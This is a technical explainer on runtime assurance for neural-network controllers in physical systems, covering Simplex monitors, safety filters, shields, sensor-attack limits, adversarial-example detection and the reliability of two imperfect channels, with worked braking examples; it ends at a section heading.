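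When $C_S$ has no known formula, the monitor can simulate the fallback instead. It starts from $x'$ and runs the fallback forward until the machine reaches a small set known to be invariant, such as standing still. If the simulated path breaks no limit, the monitor accepts the command. Auto GCAS, the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system, checks its projected recovery manoeuvre against a terrain map in this way. Hobbs and colleagues point out that long forecasts are more sensitive to noise, and that checking the simulated path only at separate instants doesn't strictly rule out a violation between them.

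### The braking example in full

The car is travelling at 20 m/s, its brakes deliver 5 m/s², and the monitor runs every 0.1 seconds. The network proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s² until the next check. In that time the car covers

$$20 \times 0.1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 \times 0.1^2 = 2.01 \text{ m}$$

and reaches 20.2 m/s. To stop from that speed it needs

$$\frac{20.2^2}{2 \times 5} = 40.80 \text{ m}.$$

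The monitor therefore allows the command only if the gap exceeds 42.81 metres. If the network had proposed holding the car's speed, 42 metres would have been enough. With a gap between 40 and 42 metres, the car is still in the safe set because it could stop if it braked at once, but only a command to slow down can keep it there.

The same calculation appears in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that researchers at Mobileye and Intel introduced. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, sets out the formula with its proof. For a stationary obstacle it reduces to

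$$d > v\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v + a\rho)^2}{2b},$$

where $\rho$ is the longest time before braking starts, $a$ the highest acceleration during that time and $b$ the braking rate. With $\rho = 0.1$ the result is again 42.81 metres. If the obstacle is a car moving away at speed $v_f$ that can brake at no more than $b_f$, the formula subtracts that car's own stopping distance, $v_f^2/(2b_f)$. For a car ahead that also drives at 20 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², this is 25 metres, so a gap of 17.81 metres is enough.

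*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes RSS as a control envelope. When the car is at a safe distance, it may accelerate or brake freely within its physical limits. Otherwise, it must carry out a fixed response. This is close to the Simplex rule, except that RSS assumes the highest acceleration regardless of what the network has proposed, so it would require 42.81 metres even if the network proposed only holding the car's speed.

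Real sensors are inexact and real brakes take time to act. The monitor has to assume the worst value of each, which enlarges the required gap:

| What the monitor allows for | Required gap |
|---|---|
| Exact readings, immediate braking | 42.81 m |
| Measured gap up to 0.5 m too long | 43.31 m |
| True speed up to 0.5 m/s above the measured speed | 44.91 m |
| Brakes that act 0.3 s late, while the car keeps accelerating | 51.42 m |
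| All three together | 54.23 m |

Delay has the largest effect here, because the car keeps moving and gains speed during the delay. The extra 11 metres also reduce availability, because the monitor will now override the network in many situations where the car could have stopped.

### Filtering the command

Safety filtering, which Hobbs and colleagues call *active set invariance filtering*, usually relies on a *control barrier function*, a function $h$ that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge, and for which some available command always satisfies the filter's condition. For a system that moves in discrete steps, *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) builds on the condition

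$$h(F(x,u)) \ge (1 - \gamma)\,h(x), \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1.$$

Among the commands that meet it, the filter picks the one closest to the network's.

In the car, $h$ is the spare stopping distance, so $\gamma$ is the share of it that the car may use up in one step. At 20 m/s the left-hand side works out as $d - 42 - 0.405u - 0.001u^2$. If the network keeps asking for 2 m/s², the car receives these accelerations, in m/s²:

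| Gap at 20 m/s | Simplex | Filter, $\gamma = 1$ | Filter, $\gamma = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 m | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| 60 m | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| 50 m | +2 | +2 | −2.5 |
| 42 m | −5 | 0 | −4.5 |
| 41 m | −5 | −2.5 | −4.7 |
| 40 m | −5 | −5 | −5 |

With $\gamma = 1$ the filter is hardly gentler than Simplex. At 41 metres it brakes at half strength for a tenth of a second, which uses up the spare distance, and then it has to brake fully. With $\gamma = 0.1$ it brakes smoothly, but it begins to restrict the network at 68 metres, long before a Simplex monitor would intervene. So a filter makes smaller corrections than Simplex, but it may make many more of them.

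For machines whose motion depends linearly on the command, the continuous-time version of this problem is a *quadratic program*, a type of optimisation that computers solve quickly. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) applied it to adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, with actuator limits included.

A proof for a filter must show that the condition keeps the system in the safe set and that, from every state in that set, at least one available command satisfies the condition. The second part is easy for the car, because full braking leaves $h$ unchanged and so meets the condition for any $\gamma$. But if a comfort rule limits braking to 3 m/s², no command at 40 metres satisfies both the rule and the condition, so the optimisation has no solution. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*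 (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives tests for systems with linear dynamics that show in advance where a solution always exists. For other systems, Hobbs and colleagues advise keeping a backup controller, as in the Simplex design, for when the optimisation has no solution.

If a designer set $h$ to the gap $d$ alone in the continuous-time version, the filter would have nothing to adjust, because braking changes the speed at once but the gap only later.

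### Shields for discrete decisions

A *shield* works with controllers that choose from a short list of actions, such as opening or closing a valve, and enforces safety rules about the order and timing of events. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) shows how to compute a shield automatically from rules written in *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about time.

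Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. A learned controller opens and closes the inflow valve to save energy. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and after each change the valve must keep its setting for three seconds to limit wear. With $G$ for "always" and $X$ for "at the next step", one half of the valve rule reads

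$$G\big((\text{close} \wedge X\,\text{open}) \rightarrow (XX\,\text{open} \wedge XXX\,\text{open})\big).$$

If the valve is closed now and open at the next step, it must stay open for the two steps after that.

The shield's designers also need an *abstraction*, a coarse model of everything the tank might do. The algorithm combines the rules and the abstraction into a 602-state game between the controller and the tank, in which the water flow is always the worst the abstraction allows. It finds the *winning region*, the states from which the controller can avoid every violation however the tank behaves. This region is the discrete counterpart of the safe set, and the shield permits exactly the actions that are certain to keep the system within it.

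For the tank, the shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres and requires an open valve below 4 litres, although neither number was written into the rules. If the valve opened at 94 litres, it could add 6 litres before it was allowed to close again, and the tank would be full. If it closed at 3 litres, it would have to stay closed while 3 litres could run out, leaving the tank empty.

A shield can give the network a list of safe actions to choose from, or replace an unsafe choice after the network makes it. The second form also works with an already trained network. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield enforces the rules and interferes as little as possible, but both results are relative to the abstraction. If the abstraction is vague, the shield has to forbid actions that would be harmless in the real tank. If the real tank does something the abstraction excludes, such as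 taking in 3 litres per second, the game counts as won by the controller under the construction from then on, and the shield no longer protects anything.

### Black-Box Simplex: checking the plan instead of the planner

The original Simplex proof requires a fallback that engineers have verified in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed this requirement by checking more while the machine runs ("CPS" stands for cyber-physical systems, physical machines under software control). Each cycle has four steps:

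1. The network proposes a command for the next time step.
2. A second controller, which may itself be an unverified neural network, extends the proposal into a complete plan. The plan begins with the network's command and ends in something that can go on forever, such as standing still or circling.
3. The monitor simulates the plan. If it breaks no limit, the monitor stores it in place of the previous plan. If it breaks a limit, or the simulation doesn't finish in time, the monitor keeps the previous plan.
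4. The machine carries out the first command of the stored plan, and the monitor removes that command from the plan.

The safety proof is again an induction. The machine starts with a safe plan, and the monitor replaces it only with another safe plan. After the machine carries out the first command of a safe plan, the rest of the plan is still safe. The machine therefore always has a safe plan to follow, even if both controllers produce nonsense. A monitor that rejected every new plan would also satisfy this theorem, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second one about availability. The network stays in control throughout if every command it proposes can be followed by some safe plan, the second controller always finds such a plan, and the monitor accepts every safe plan.

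In their first case study, 12 simulated robots started on a circle and crossed to the opposite side. The researchers cut short both controllers' calculations so that they would sometimes fail. The monitor rejected ten plans, every robot reached its target, and the closest two robots came to each other was 1.724 units, just above the minimum allowed distance of 1.7.

The second study used simulated F-16s that all flew towards the centre of a circle. The second controller was a set of neural networks that approximate ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Most analysis of ACAS Xu covers encounters between two aircraft, but the researchers adapted the system to larger groups. They set a minimum separation of 1,500 feet, three times the usual threshold for a near collision.

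| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

The four-aircraft case illustrates the second theorem. The networks alone kept the aircraft safe but sent them on wide detours. Black-Box Simplex also kept them safe, and let them fly nearly straight.

The method depends heavily on simulation speed. On a laptop, the code simulated one F-16 about 55 times faster than real time. The controllers chose a new command every two seconds, and in that time the laptop could simulate about 110 seconds of flight for one aircraft but only about 7 seconds for fifteen. Crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes, so a real fleet of fifteen would need faster code or several processors. With a slower check, the aircraft would remain safe but would spend much of their time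 following stored plans instead of carrying out their mission.

### Neural Simplex: returning control and retraining

In the classic design, the network loses control after one bad command and regains it only when a person restores it. *Neural Simplex Architecture*, by Phan, Grosu and colleagues, describes a design that retrains the network in the meantime and returns control to it automatically.

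Their first case study is a small simulated rover that drives around obstacles to a target. At its top speed of 0.8 m/s it needs 0.2 metres to brake, and it must stop at least 0.2 metres from any obstacle. At each step, the monitor simulates the network's command for a tenth of a second and rejects it if the rover would then be too close to an obstacle to stop in time. At top speed, this limit is 0.41 metres, which includes a small allowance for objects between the rover's sensor beams. When the monitor rejects a command, the fallback brakes the rover, turns it to a clear direction and moves off.

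The rejected command never reaches the wheels, but the training program records it with a large penalty. While the fallback drives, the network keeps proposing commands, and the program simulates each one for one step and uses the result to update the network. The network regains control once the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The difference between 0.41 and 0.81 metres prevents rapid switching between the network and the fallback. The safety proof still holds after retraining because it does not depend on the network's behaviour.

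The fallback intervened in 456 of 10,000 trips, which produced about 71,000 training updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without its fallback from 1,000 starting points. The number of trips in which it proposed a command that would have triggered an override fell from 100 to 8, so the rover still needs its fallback. The number that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. Three million further steps of ordinary training helped much less, probably because the retraining concentrated on situations in which the network had just failed. All these tests used the same 12 obstacles as the training, so they are weaker evidence about unfamiliar surroundings.

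The second study simulated an artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with diabetes. Too much insulin is dangerous, and no controller can remove it once it has been delivered, so the fallback can only switch the pump off, and must do so early. The researchers deliberately under-trained the network. On its own, it reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs, and after 61 retraining updates it did so in none. A network that was well trained from the start would have shown a smaller improvement.

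A smaller experiment, on balancing a pendulum, compared two ways to train a network behind a safety layer. When the researchers replaced each unsafe command with a safe one and trained the network only on the replacement, it still proposed unsafe commands in all 1,000 test runs. When they trained it on its own unsafe commands with a penalty, it proposed none. A network trained behind a safety layer without such a penalty can therefore come to depend on the layer completely. This matters if anyone plans to switch the layer off later or relies on the network's own skill as a second line of defence.

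### What the theorems assume

All these proofs have the form "if the assumptions hold, the system stays safe". There are six assumptions, and each can fail separately.

The monitor's model must be correct. Suppose the road is wet and the brakes deliver 4 m/s² instead of 5. The car in the worked example now needs 53 metres to stop, but the monitor still accepts the command at 43. The car hits the lorry at about 9 m/s, although every component worked as designed. Engineers can subtract a margin from the predicted value of $h$, as *Anytime-Valid Certification* does. The guarantee then holds if the margin covers the real prediction error. Adaptive controllers, which adjust themselves to the machine as it runs, also need such a margin. *Robust Safety Filters for Lipschitz-Bounded Adaptive Closed-Loop Systems with Structured Uncertainties* (2026) filters commands using an idealised model of the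 machine, and has to bound how far the real machine differs from that model while the controller is adapting.

The monitor also needs an accurate measurement of the state, which Phan and colleagues assume it has. A proof about the gap to the lorry guarantees nothing if the sensors have missed the lorry. When the error is small and bounded, engineers can shrink the safe set so that whenever the estimated state is inside the smaller set, the true state is inside the original one. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) takes this approach. Smoothing a noisy signal is a less obvious source of error, because the smoothed reading lags behind the true value. *The Space-Time Transform* (2026) proves that this lag can let the machine cross the safety boundary while the filter still computes a safe value. If the gap is closing at 20 m/s, a lag of 0.2 seconds makes it look 4 metres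 longer than it is.

Disturbances such as wind, slopes and other people's behaviour must stay within stated bounds. To cover them, the monitor computes all the states the machine might reach instead of a single path. For seven robots, this took Mehmood and colleagues' monitor about two milliseconds. Some disturbances are too large for any bound to be useful. In Hasuo's example, a car is surrounded by vehicles that all move towards it, and no action can prevent a collision. RSS therefore assumes that other drivers follow basic rules of responsible driving. If they don't, the proof no longer rules out a crash, though it may still help to settle who was at fault. After an unexpectedly strong push, a filter may still find commands that lead back to the safe set. If it finds none, *Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Real-Time Safe Optimal Control* (2026) suggests relaxing the constraint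 and steering back as well as possible, which is sensible but no longer guarantees safety.

The induction covers only commands that pass through the monitor, so there must be no way to bypass it. If a bug or an attack lets the network's software write directly to the actuators, change the stored plan or alter the sensor data, the theorem no longer applies to the system.

The check must run on time. If the monitor in the braking example misses one cycle, the car accelerates for 0.2 seconds instead of 0.1 and needs 45.66 metres to stop. A car that the monitor allowed to accelerate with 43 metres left can then no longer stop in time. The stored plan in Black-Box Simplex protects against slow controllers and slow simulations, but the component that carries out the plan must never be late. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* adds that some properties engineers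 can prove at the design stage take too long to evaluate in operation, so a monitor cannot enforce every verified property.

Finally, the fallback must work from the state in which it takes over. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, in *Provable Correct and Adaptive Simplex Architecture for Bounded-Liveness Properties*, criticise the many papers that assume a verified fallback and a correct switching rule, because the architecture guarantees nothing without both. Verifying the fallback is usually the hardest part, and a verified fallback tends to be so cautious that it takes control from the network far more often than necessary.

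One approach is to prove a modest safe region in advance and extend it during operation. When the network's action would take the system outside the region, the system tries to prove that the fallback could recover from there. If the proof succeeds, the network may continue, and the new states are added to the region. On a simulated racetrack, the initial proof took about 20 minutes on a desktop computer, each extension less than a second, and a routine check about 10 milliseconds. The first lap needed many extensions and later laps about 40 each. Trying to prove larger areas at once required fewer proofs but failed more often, so the fallback had to take over 268 times instead of 123. The simulated car was a single point that could change its speed instantly. A real car's fallback would be harder to verify because brakes take time to act and tyres can slide.

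## Limits when the monitor sees only part of the situation

The Simplex architecture is meant to let engineers retrain or replace the network without redoing the safety argument, because that argument depends on the check. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) establishes when this works. It doesn't work for one common way of approving commands, and even a well-designed check has to sacrifice usefulness when the sensors provide too little information.

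### How retries defeat a check

Many learned controllers generate several candidate commands, or try again after a rejection, and carry out the first one that passes. Suppose the monitor tests each command separately and wrongly admits 5% of bad ones. If the network submits $k$ bad commands and the monitor's errors are independent, the probability that at least one gets through is

$$1 - 0.95^k,$$

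which is 0.40 for 10 tries and 0.92 for 50. The network doesn't have to be looking for a weakness in the check. Varied proposals and persistence are enough.

The probability grows faster or slower depending on whether the monitor's errors coincide:

| Bad commands submitted | Errors always coincide | Errors independent | Errors never coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
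| 20 | 0.05 | 0.64 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 1 |

The monitor's errors coincide when they have a single cause. If a faulty reading makes the gap to a lorry look too long, the monitor checks every command against the same wrong gap, so retrying does little to raise the chance that it accepts an unsafe command. Errors are closer to independent if the monitor runs a new random simulation for each command. In the worst case they never coincide, and each extra try raises that chance by the full five percentage points.

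These figures assume that every proposal is bad. If half the proposals are good and the monitor admits all the good ones, the first command to pass is bad just under 5% of the time, however many tries the network has. A better network therefore greatly reduces the problem, but the safety argument then depends on the network again. Designers can also cap the number of tries. Synergistic Simplex, for instance, allows only one request for a new proposal, and a limit of two tries would keep the risk in this example below 10%.

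### Approving a set of commands first

As a remedy, Wan and colleagues propose reversing the order. Before the network selects a command, the monitor computes a set of admissible commands, such as every braking rate above 2 m/s². The network can then select any command in the set, after any number of attempts, and a choice outside the set triggers the fallback. A command is *viable* if it keeps the system within its limits and leaves the fallback able to take over. Engineers now have to control the probability that the set contains even one command that is not viable.

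The worst-case risk of carrying out a bad proposal equals the probability that the set of commands the monitor lets through contains a bad one. No network can get a bad command through if the set contains none, but if it contains one, some conceivable network would pick it every time, and a guarantee for all networks has to cover that network. The risk is therefore guaranteed to be at most 1% for any network if and only if the set contains a bad command at most 1% of the time.

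The condition is sufficient for safety but not necessary. If a command fails it, there is no proof that the fallback can recover, but the car may still avoid a crash, for instance because a lorry in its path drives off. The safety guarantee also requires a verified fallback and a monitor that the network cannot bypass. A rule that skips the check whenever the network's confidence score is high would be such a bypass. Using the network's suggestions to remove commands from the permitted set does not weaken the guarantee.

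The risks of separate decisions add up. A monitor that decides ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions in an hour, so a risk bound of one in a million per decision becomes 3.6% for the hour. Wan and colleagues recommend confining the uncertainty to the estimate of the machine's state. The monitor maintains a region that contains the true state throughout the hour with a probability of, say, 99.9%, and allows only commands that are viable for every state in the region. Checking the commands is deterministic, so the risk bound for the hour is 0.1%, plus any remaining doubt about the fallback's proof.

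The 99.9% has to apply to the whole state at once. If a monitor estimates 13 quantities separately, each with a 95% interval and independent errors, all 13 intervals contain the true values only 51% of the time.

Retries do not weaken a safety filter that has the exact state and a correct model, because the filter already works with a set of permitted commands.

### When two situations look alike

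Suppose a car is driving at 10 m/s, 50 metres from a parked lorry. On a dry road it can brake at 5 m/s² and stop in 10 metres, but on black ice it can brake at only 1 m/s² and needs all 50. The network proposes to hold speed, which is safe for now on the dry road, but on the ice the car has to brake immediately.

The monitor has to decide from its sensor readings, which may look much the same on both surfaces. The *total variation distance*, $\delta$, measures how much the readings differ. It is the largest difference, over all yes-or-no tests on the readings, between the probability of "yes" on one surface and on the other. $\delta$ is 0 if the readings are indistinguishable and 1 if some test always tells the surfaces apart.

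Let $\bar\alpha$ be the bound on the risk that the monitor's set contains a bad command when the road is icy. Let $\beta$ be the lost usefulness, the permitted probability that the monitor refuses to let the car hold speed when the road is dry. The second theorem of Wan and colleagues is

$$\bar\alpha + \beta + \delta \ge 1.$$

Suppose $\delta$ is 0.1 and the system must be useful 80% of the time, so the monitor must admit "hold speed" on at least 80% of dry-road occasions. The monitor's decision is a yes-or-no test on the readings, so the probability of admitting the command can differ by at most 0.1 between dry and icy roads. The monitor therefore admits the command on at least 70% of icy occasions, and the risk bound cannot be below 0.7. More computing power does not help, because the argument applies to any rule that uses those readings.

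The probability of 0.7 applies only when the road is icy, and it is not an accident rate. If one such occasion in 10,000 is icy, the monitor wrongly admits the command on at least 7 occasions in 100,000. Some operators might accept that rate, but they would be relying on ice staying rare, and the theorem does not limit how far the rate could rise in a cold winter.

A car with poor sensors can still be safe. The operator can keep it off the road in freezing weather, which rules out icy roads. The monitor can allow only commands that are viable on both dry and icy roads, which here means braking at once. If no proposed command is viable on both, the system can switch to a fallback that engineers have verified for both. These options reduce availability. With a clear gap of 50 metres, a car that treats every road as icy can drive at no more than 10 m/s, while on a road known to be dry it could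 drive at 22 m/s.

### Measurements that an attacker may have falsified

Sensors that capture only part of the situation can still give accurate readings, but an attacker who controls some of them can deliberately create a common-cause failure, because the same false reading may reach both the network and its monitor. Engineers cannot measure a rate for such attacks as they can for random sensor errors.

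Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, derives what a monitor needs when it sees only part of the situation. The paper considers a mobile phone network in which a learned controller shifts traffic between radio cells and a verified fallback takes over before any cell is overloaded. Some of the monitor's measurements come from customers' handsets, and an attacker who owns a handset can send false readings. Cryptographic signatures don't prevent this, because they can show which device sent a reading but not whether the reading is true.

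If three gauges measure the same gap and at most one is wrong, the monitor can trust the reading that two of them share. With only two gauges, a disagreement doesn't reveal which one is wrong. In general, if an attacker may control $q$ measurement channels, the monitor can recover the state only if the channels left after removing any $2q$ still determine it. Control theorists call this condition *2q-sparse observability*. The number is $2q$ because two different states can both fit the readings if a different group of $q$ channels is assumed false for each state.

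Al-Eryani proves that, without measurement noise, this condition is necessary and sufficient for a monitor that guarantees safety and never interrupts the controller while the system is comfortably safe. The proof of necessity also assumes that the controller can drive the system into the states that the attacker can hide, which is sometimes impossible with too few actuators.

However, a monitor only has to determine whether the system is near its safety limit, which can take less information than determining the whole state. In a simulated ring of six cells with eight measurement channels, the monitor could tolerate one falsified channel if the safety limit applied to every cell, two if it applied to a single cell, and three if it applied to the total load. With a limit on three of the six cells, it could still tolerate only one in the arrangements tested. On networks arranged as a one-way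 chain, the narrower limits did not increase the number of falsified channels the monitor could tolerate.

Measurements that the attacker cannot influence, such as counters that run inside the base station, out of the handsets' reach, helped more. With three such counters, the trusted measurements determined the state on their own, so the system could tolerate false data on all six handset channels at once. Without using the knowledge of which channels were trusted, it could tolerate only two false channels. With two trusted counters, that knowledge did not increase the number of false channels the system could tolerate. These numbers come from one small network, but in any system, once the trusted sensors can determine the state by themselves, false readings from the others can no longer mislead the monitor.

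Real sensors are noisy, so it also matters how clearly the remaining channels show a change in the safety-relevant quantity. Al-Eryani's margin $\gamma$ measures this after the removal of the worst $2q$ channels. The condition becomes

$$\gamma \ge \frac{2\bar v}{\tau - \tau_0},$$

where $\bar v$ bounds the noise over the observation period, $\tau$ is the level at which the monitor hands over to the fallback, and $\tau_0$ is the level up to which the network should keep control. In the simulated system, with $\gamma = 0.913$, $\tau = 0.30$ and $\tau_0 = 0.20$, the condition allows noise up to about 0.046.

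If the condition fails, a cautious monitor can still preserve safety by switching to the fallback whenever any state that fits the readings is too close to the limit. In a simulation with more falsified channels than the system could tolerate, this monitor kept the load deviation at 58% of its safe limit. A monitor that relied on only one of the fitting states never intervened, and the deviation reached 53 times the limit. The cautious monitor reduces availability, because an attacker can force it to switch to the fallback. It also has to allow for the age of its readings. Without this allowance, the deviation reached 18 times the limit.

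Engineers can misjudge how many falsified channels their system tolerates. When Al-Eryani estimated the system's model from recorded data, with an error of 0.14%, the standard yes-or-no test for observability gave three tolerable channels, although the true number was one. The margin for two falsified channels should have been zero, but in the estimated model it was tiny and positive. A count of tolerable channels is therefore meaningful only together with the smallest margin the engineers accept.

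The theory assumes linear dynamics and an attacker who always controls the same channels. An attacker who switches between channels can defeat systems that would otherwise be safe. A controller can sometimes find safe commands without first identifying the false sensors, and *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2024) gives conditions under which this is possible. In *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025) compute commands directly from past readings, using cautious bounds on a control barrier function. This avoids searching through combinations of suspect sensors, which quickly becomes too slow for real-time control.

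### Detecting altered images

An *adversarial input* is one that somebody has changed slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. The change to an image may be too small for a person to notice. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that detecting the tampering, as a monitor must, is only slightly easier than classifying the altered image correctly.

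Suppose a detector is robust up to a distance $\varepsilon$. It reads the original image correctly, and for every altered version within $\varepsilon$ it gives either the right answer or an alarm. Tramèr turns this detector into a classifier that always answers, and answers correctly for alterations up to $\varepsilon/2$:

1. Run the detector on the altered image. If it gives an answer, use it.
2. If it raises an alarm, search the images within $\varepsilon/2$ of the altered one for an image that the detector accepts, and use the answer for that image.

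The search must succeed, because the original image is within range and the detector accepts it. Any other image the search finds is at most $\varepsilon/2 + \varepsilon/2 = \varepsilon$ from the original, so the detector's answer for it is also correct. A similar construction turns a classifier that is robust up to $\varepsilon/2$ into a detector that is robust up to $\varepsilon$. Allowing a system to raise an alarm therefore at most doubles the size of the alterations it can handle, if computing time is unlimited.

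The search is far too slow for a good detector to immediately provide a practical classifier. Tramèr argues that the result can still be used to test published claims, because the construction needs no extra data, and training data seems to limit robust classifiers more than computing power does. For 12 of 14 published detectors, the claimed performance implied a classifier far better than any known. One detector claimed 75% accuracy at an alteration size where the implied classifier would have had to beat a record of 30%. Most of the detectors had been tested only against a fixed set of attacks, and later researchers broke many of them with attacks designed for each defence.

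Robust classifiers still fall well short of the accuracy of ordinary ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust classifiers with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, the most robust model was right on 75.3% of images when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness steps. It was right on 93.6% of unaltered images, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. By Tramèr's theorem, a detector that did better than 75.3% against changes of up to 16 steps would imply a new record in robust classification.

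*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) offers theoretical guarantees that alterations leave detectable inconsistencies, and describes most earlier detectors as heuristics that attackers routinely bypass. If its guarantees cover every alteration up to a given size, they imply that a classifier robust to alterations of half that size exists, so they should be judged by the same standard as a claim of robust classification.

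The theorem's proof requires a measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The usual measure of a sticker's size does not, so the theorem doesn't cover a sticker on a road sign. It also counts any alarm on an altered image as a success, even if the alteration was harmless. In a car, such an alarm could cause an unnecessary stop. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) therefore makes the penalty for an alarm depend on the size of the alteration.

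Computing time may also matter more than Tramèr expected. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, prove that for some tasks with many valid answers, a defence that does extra computation after seeing the input is stronger than any fixed model published in advance. However, they constructed these tasks for the proof, which depends on cryptographic assumptions. A moving car also has little time for extra computation.

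These limits do not apply to a monitor with a separate sensor. A lidar distance check, for example, does not depend on whether the camera image is genuine, so an attacker would also have to spoof the lidar to defeat it.

### What extra sensors and probing can change

Applying the bound $\bar\alpha + \beta + \delta \ge 1$ requires a value for $\delta$, which Wan and colleagues do not measure on a working machine. Testing a detector gives only a lower limit on $\delta$. If the detector raises an alarm on 90% of icy roads and 5% of dry ones, $\delta$ is at least 0.85. If it does badly, the readings may be uninformative, or a better detector may be able to tell icy roads from dry ones.

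Taking more readings raises $\delta$ only slowly. For sensors that respond linearly and have Gaussian noise, Wan and colleagues show that $T$ readings give a $\delta$ of at most $\sqrt{T}/2$ times the separation of the best single reading, measured in standard deviations of the noise. Suppose a camera frame separates ice from dry road by 0.02 standard deviations. A hundred frames then give a $\delta$ of at most 0.1. To be useful 80% of the time with a 1% risk bound, the monitor needs a $\delta$ of at least 0.79, which takes at least 6,241 frames. Collecting them at ten frames a second takes over ten minutes, but the car reaches the lorry in five seconds.

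A different kind of measurement can help much more. For example, braking lightly may immediately show that the car's wheels lack grip. The theorem allows for such probing because it applies to whatever the best probing strategy can reveal. But if no available sensor or test can distinguish two situations, $\delta$ stays at zero however long the monitor observes.

Readings that separate two situations perfectly may still not be enough to approve a command. *Observation Design for Certified Control Authority* (Wan, Du and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a model of a rotating machine whose moving part must not touch its housing. Slope sensors measure how the gap varies around the circumference but not its average width, so they cannot establish that the gap at a critical point is wide enough for a restart, even though they can distinguish an evenly spaced part from a tilted one.

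With only slope sensors, testing for a particular difference in the gap took the equivalent of 8.3 measurements, but no number of measurements could certify the restart. Moving 0.23% of the measurement effort to a full scan of the gap made certification possible with 127 measurements. The researchers then tried other sets of sensors and combinations of three safety limits, choosing the measurements to test for violations as efficiently as possible. In 60% to 100% of these combinations, depending on the sensors, at least one limit took more than ten times as many measurements to certify as to test. The researchers invented the machine's limits and margins, so the ratios for a real machine could be very different, but its designers can calculate them before choosing the sensors.

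## What reliability mathematics says about two imperfect channels

Suppose that, in testing, a supervised car's network makes a dangerous mistake in one situation in 1,000, and its monitor misses one dangerous mistake in 100. Multiplying these figures gives the correct accident rate, one in 100,000 situations, only if the monitor works as well in situations where the network fails as it does elsewhere. The monitor often works worse in those situations.

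### Why the failure rates don't multiply

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain in *Modelling software design diversity* that software failures can be described with probabilities because, although software fails in a fixed set of situations, nobody can predict when the next of them will come up. The same reasoning applies to a network with fixed weights, which normally gives the same output whenever it receives the same input.

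Suppose 1% of situations are hard, perhaps because the sun is low. The network fails in 10% of the hard situations and in none of the easy ones, which gives the measured rate of 1 in 1,000. The monitor would miss a mistake in half of the hard situations and in about 0.5% of the easy ones, which averages 1 in 100. The network and the monitor then fail together in 1% × 10% × 50% of situations, or 1 in 2,000. That is 50 times as often as the multiplication predicts, because both are more likely to fail in the hard situations, even though they fail independently of each other within those situations.

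Let $\theta_A(x)$ be the probability that the network fails in a situation of kind $x$, and $\theta_B(x)$ the probability that the monitor would miss the mistake. Their averages over all situations are $p_A$ and $p_B$. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the general formula, which comes from earlier work by Littlewood and Miller:

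$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_A\,p_B + \operatorname{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B).$$

The covariance is positive if the two channels tend to have trouble with the same situations. In the example it is 0.00049, while the product is only 0.00001. The covariance can also be negative, if the monitor works best in the situations the network handles worst, and the pair is then safer than it would be if the channels failed independently.

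Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems*, report that research has found no simple upper limit for the correlation, so an assessor has to evaluate the pair as a pair. Recording each channel's separate failures during the test can help, but the results can be surprising. In one of their examples, the assessor knows that one channel fails once in 1,000 demands and the other once in 2,000, and considers every possible rate of joint failure equally likely. The assessor's median estimate of that rate is 2.5 in 10,000. The pair then handles 10,000 demands without a joint failure. If the channels failed 10 and 5 times separately, the estimate falls to 0.5 in 10,000. If neither channel failed at all, it *rises* to 4.2, because a completely clean run is likeliest when the channels' failures fall on the same few demands. (A real assessor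 would probably also start to doubt the two known rates.)

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that engineers cannot establish independence by experiment at very high reliability. To confirm that joint failures are as rare as independence predicts, engineers would have to observe the pair long enough to see some, which is the wait they meant to avoid by multiplying the two channels' failure probabilities.

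### Separately written programs that failed together

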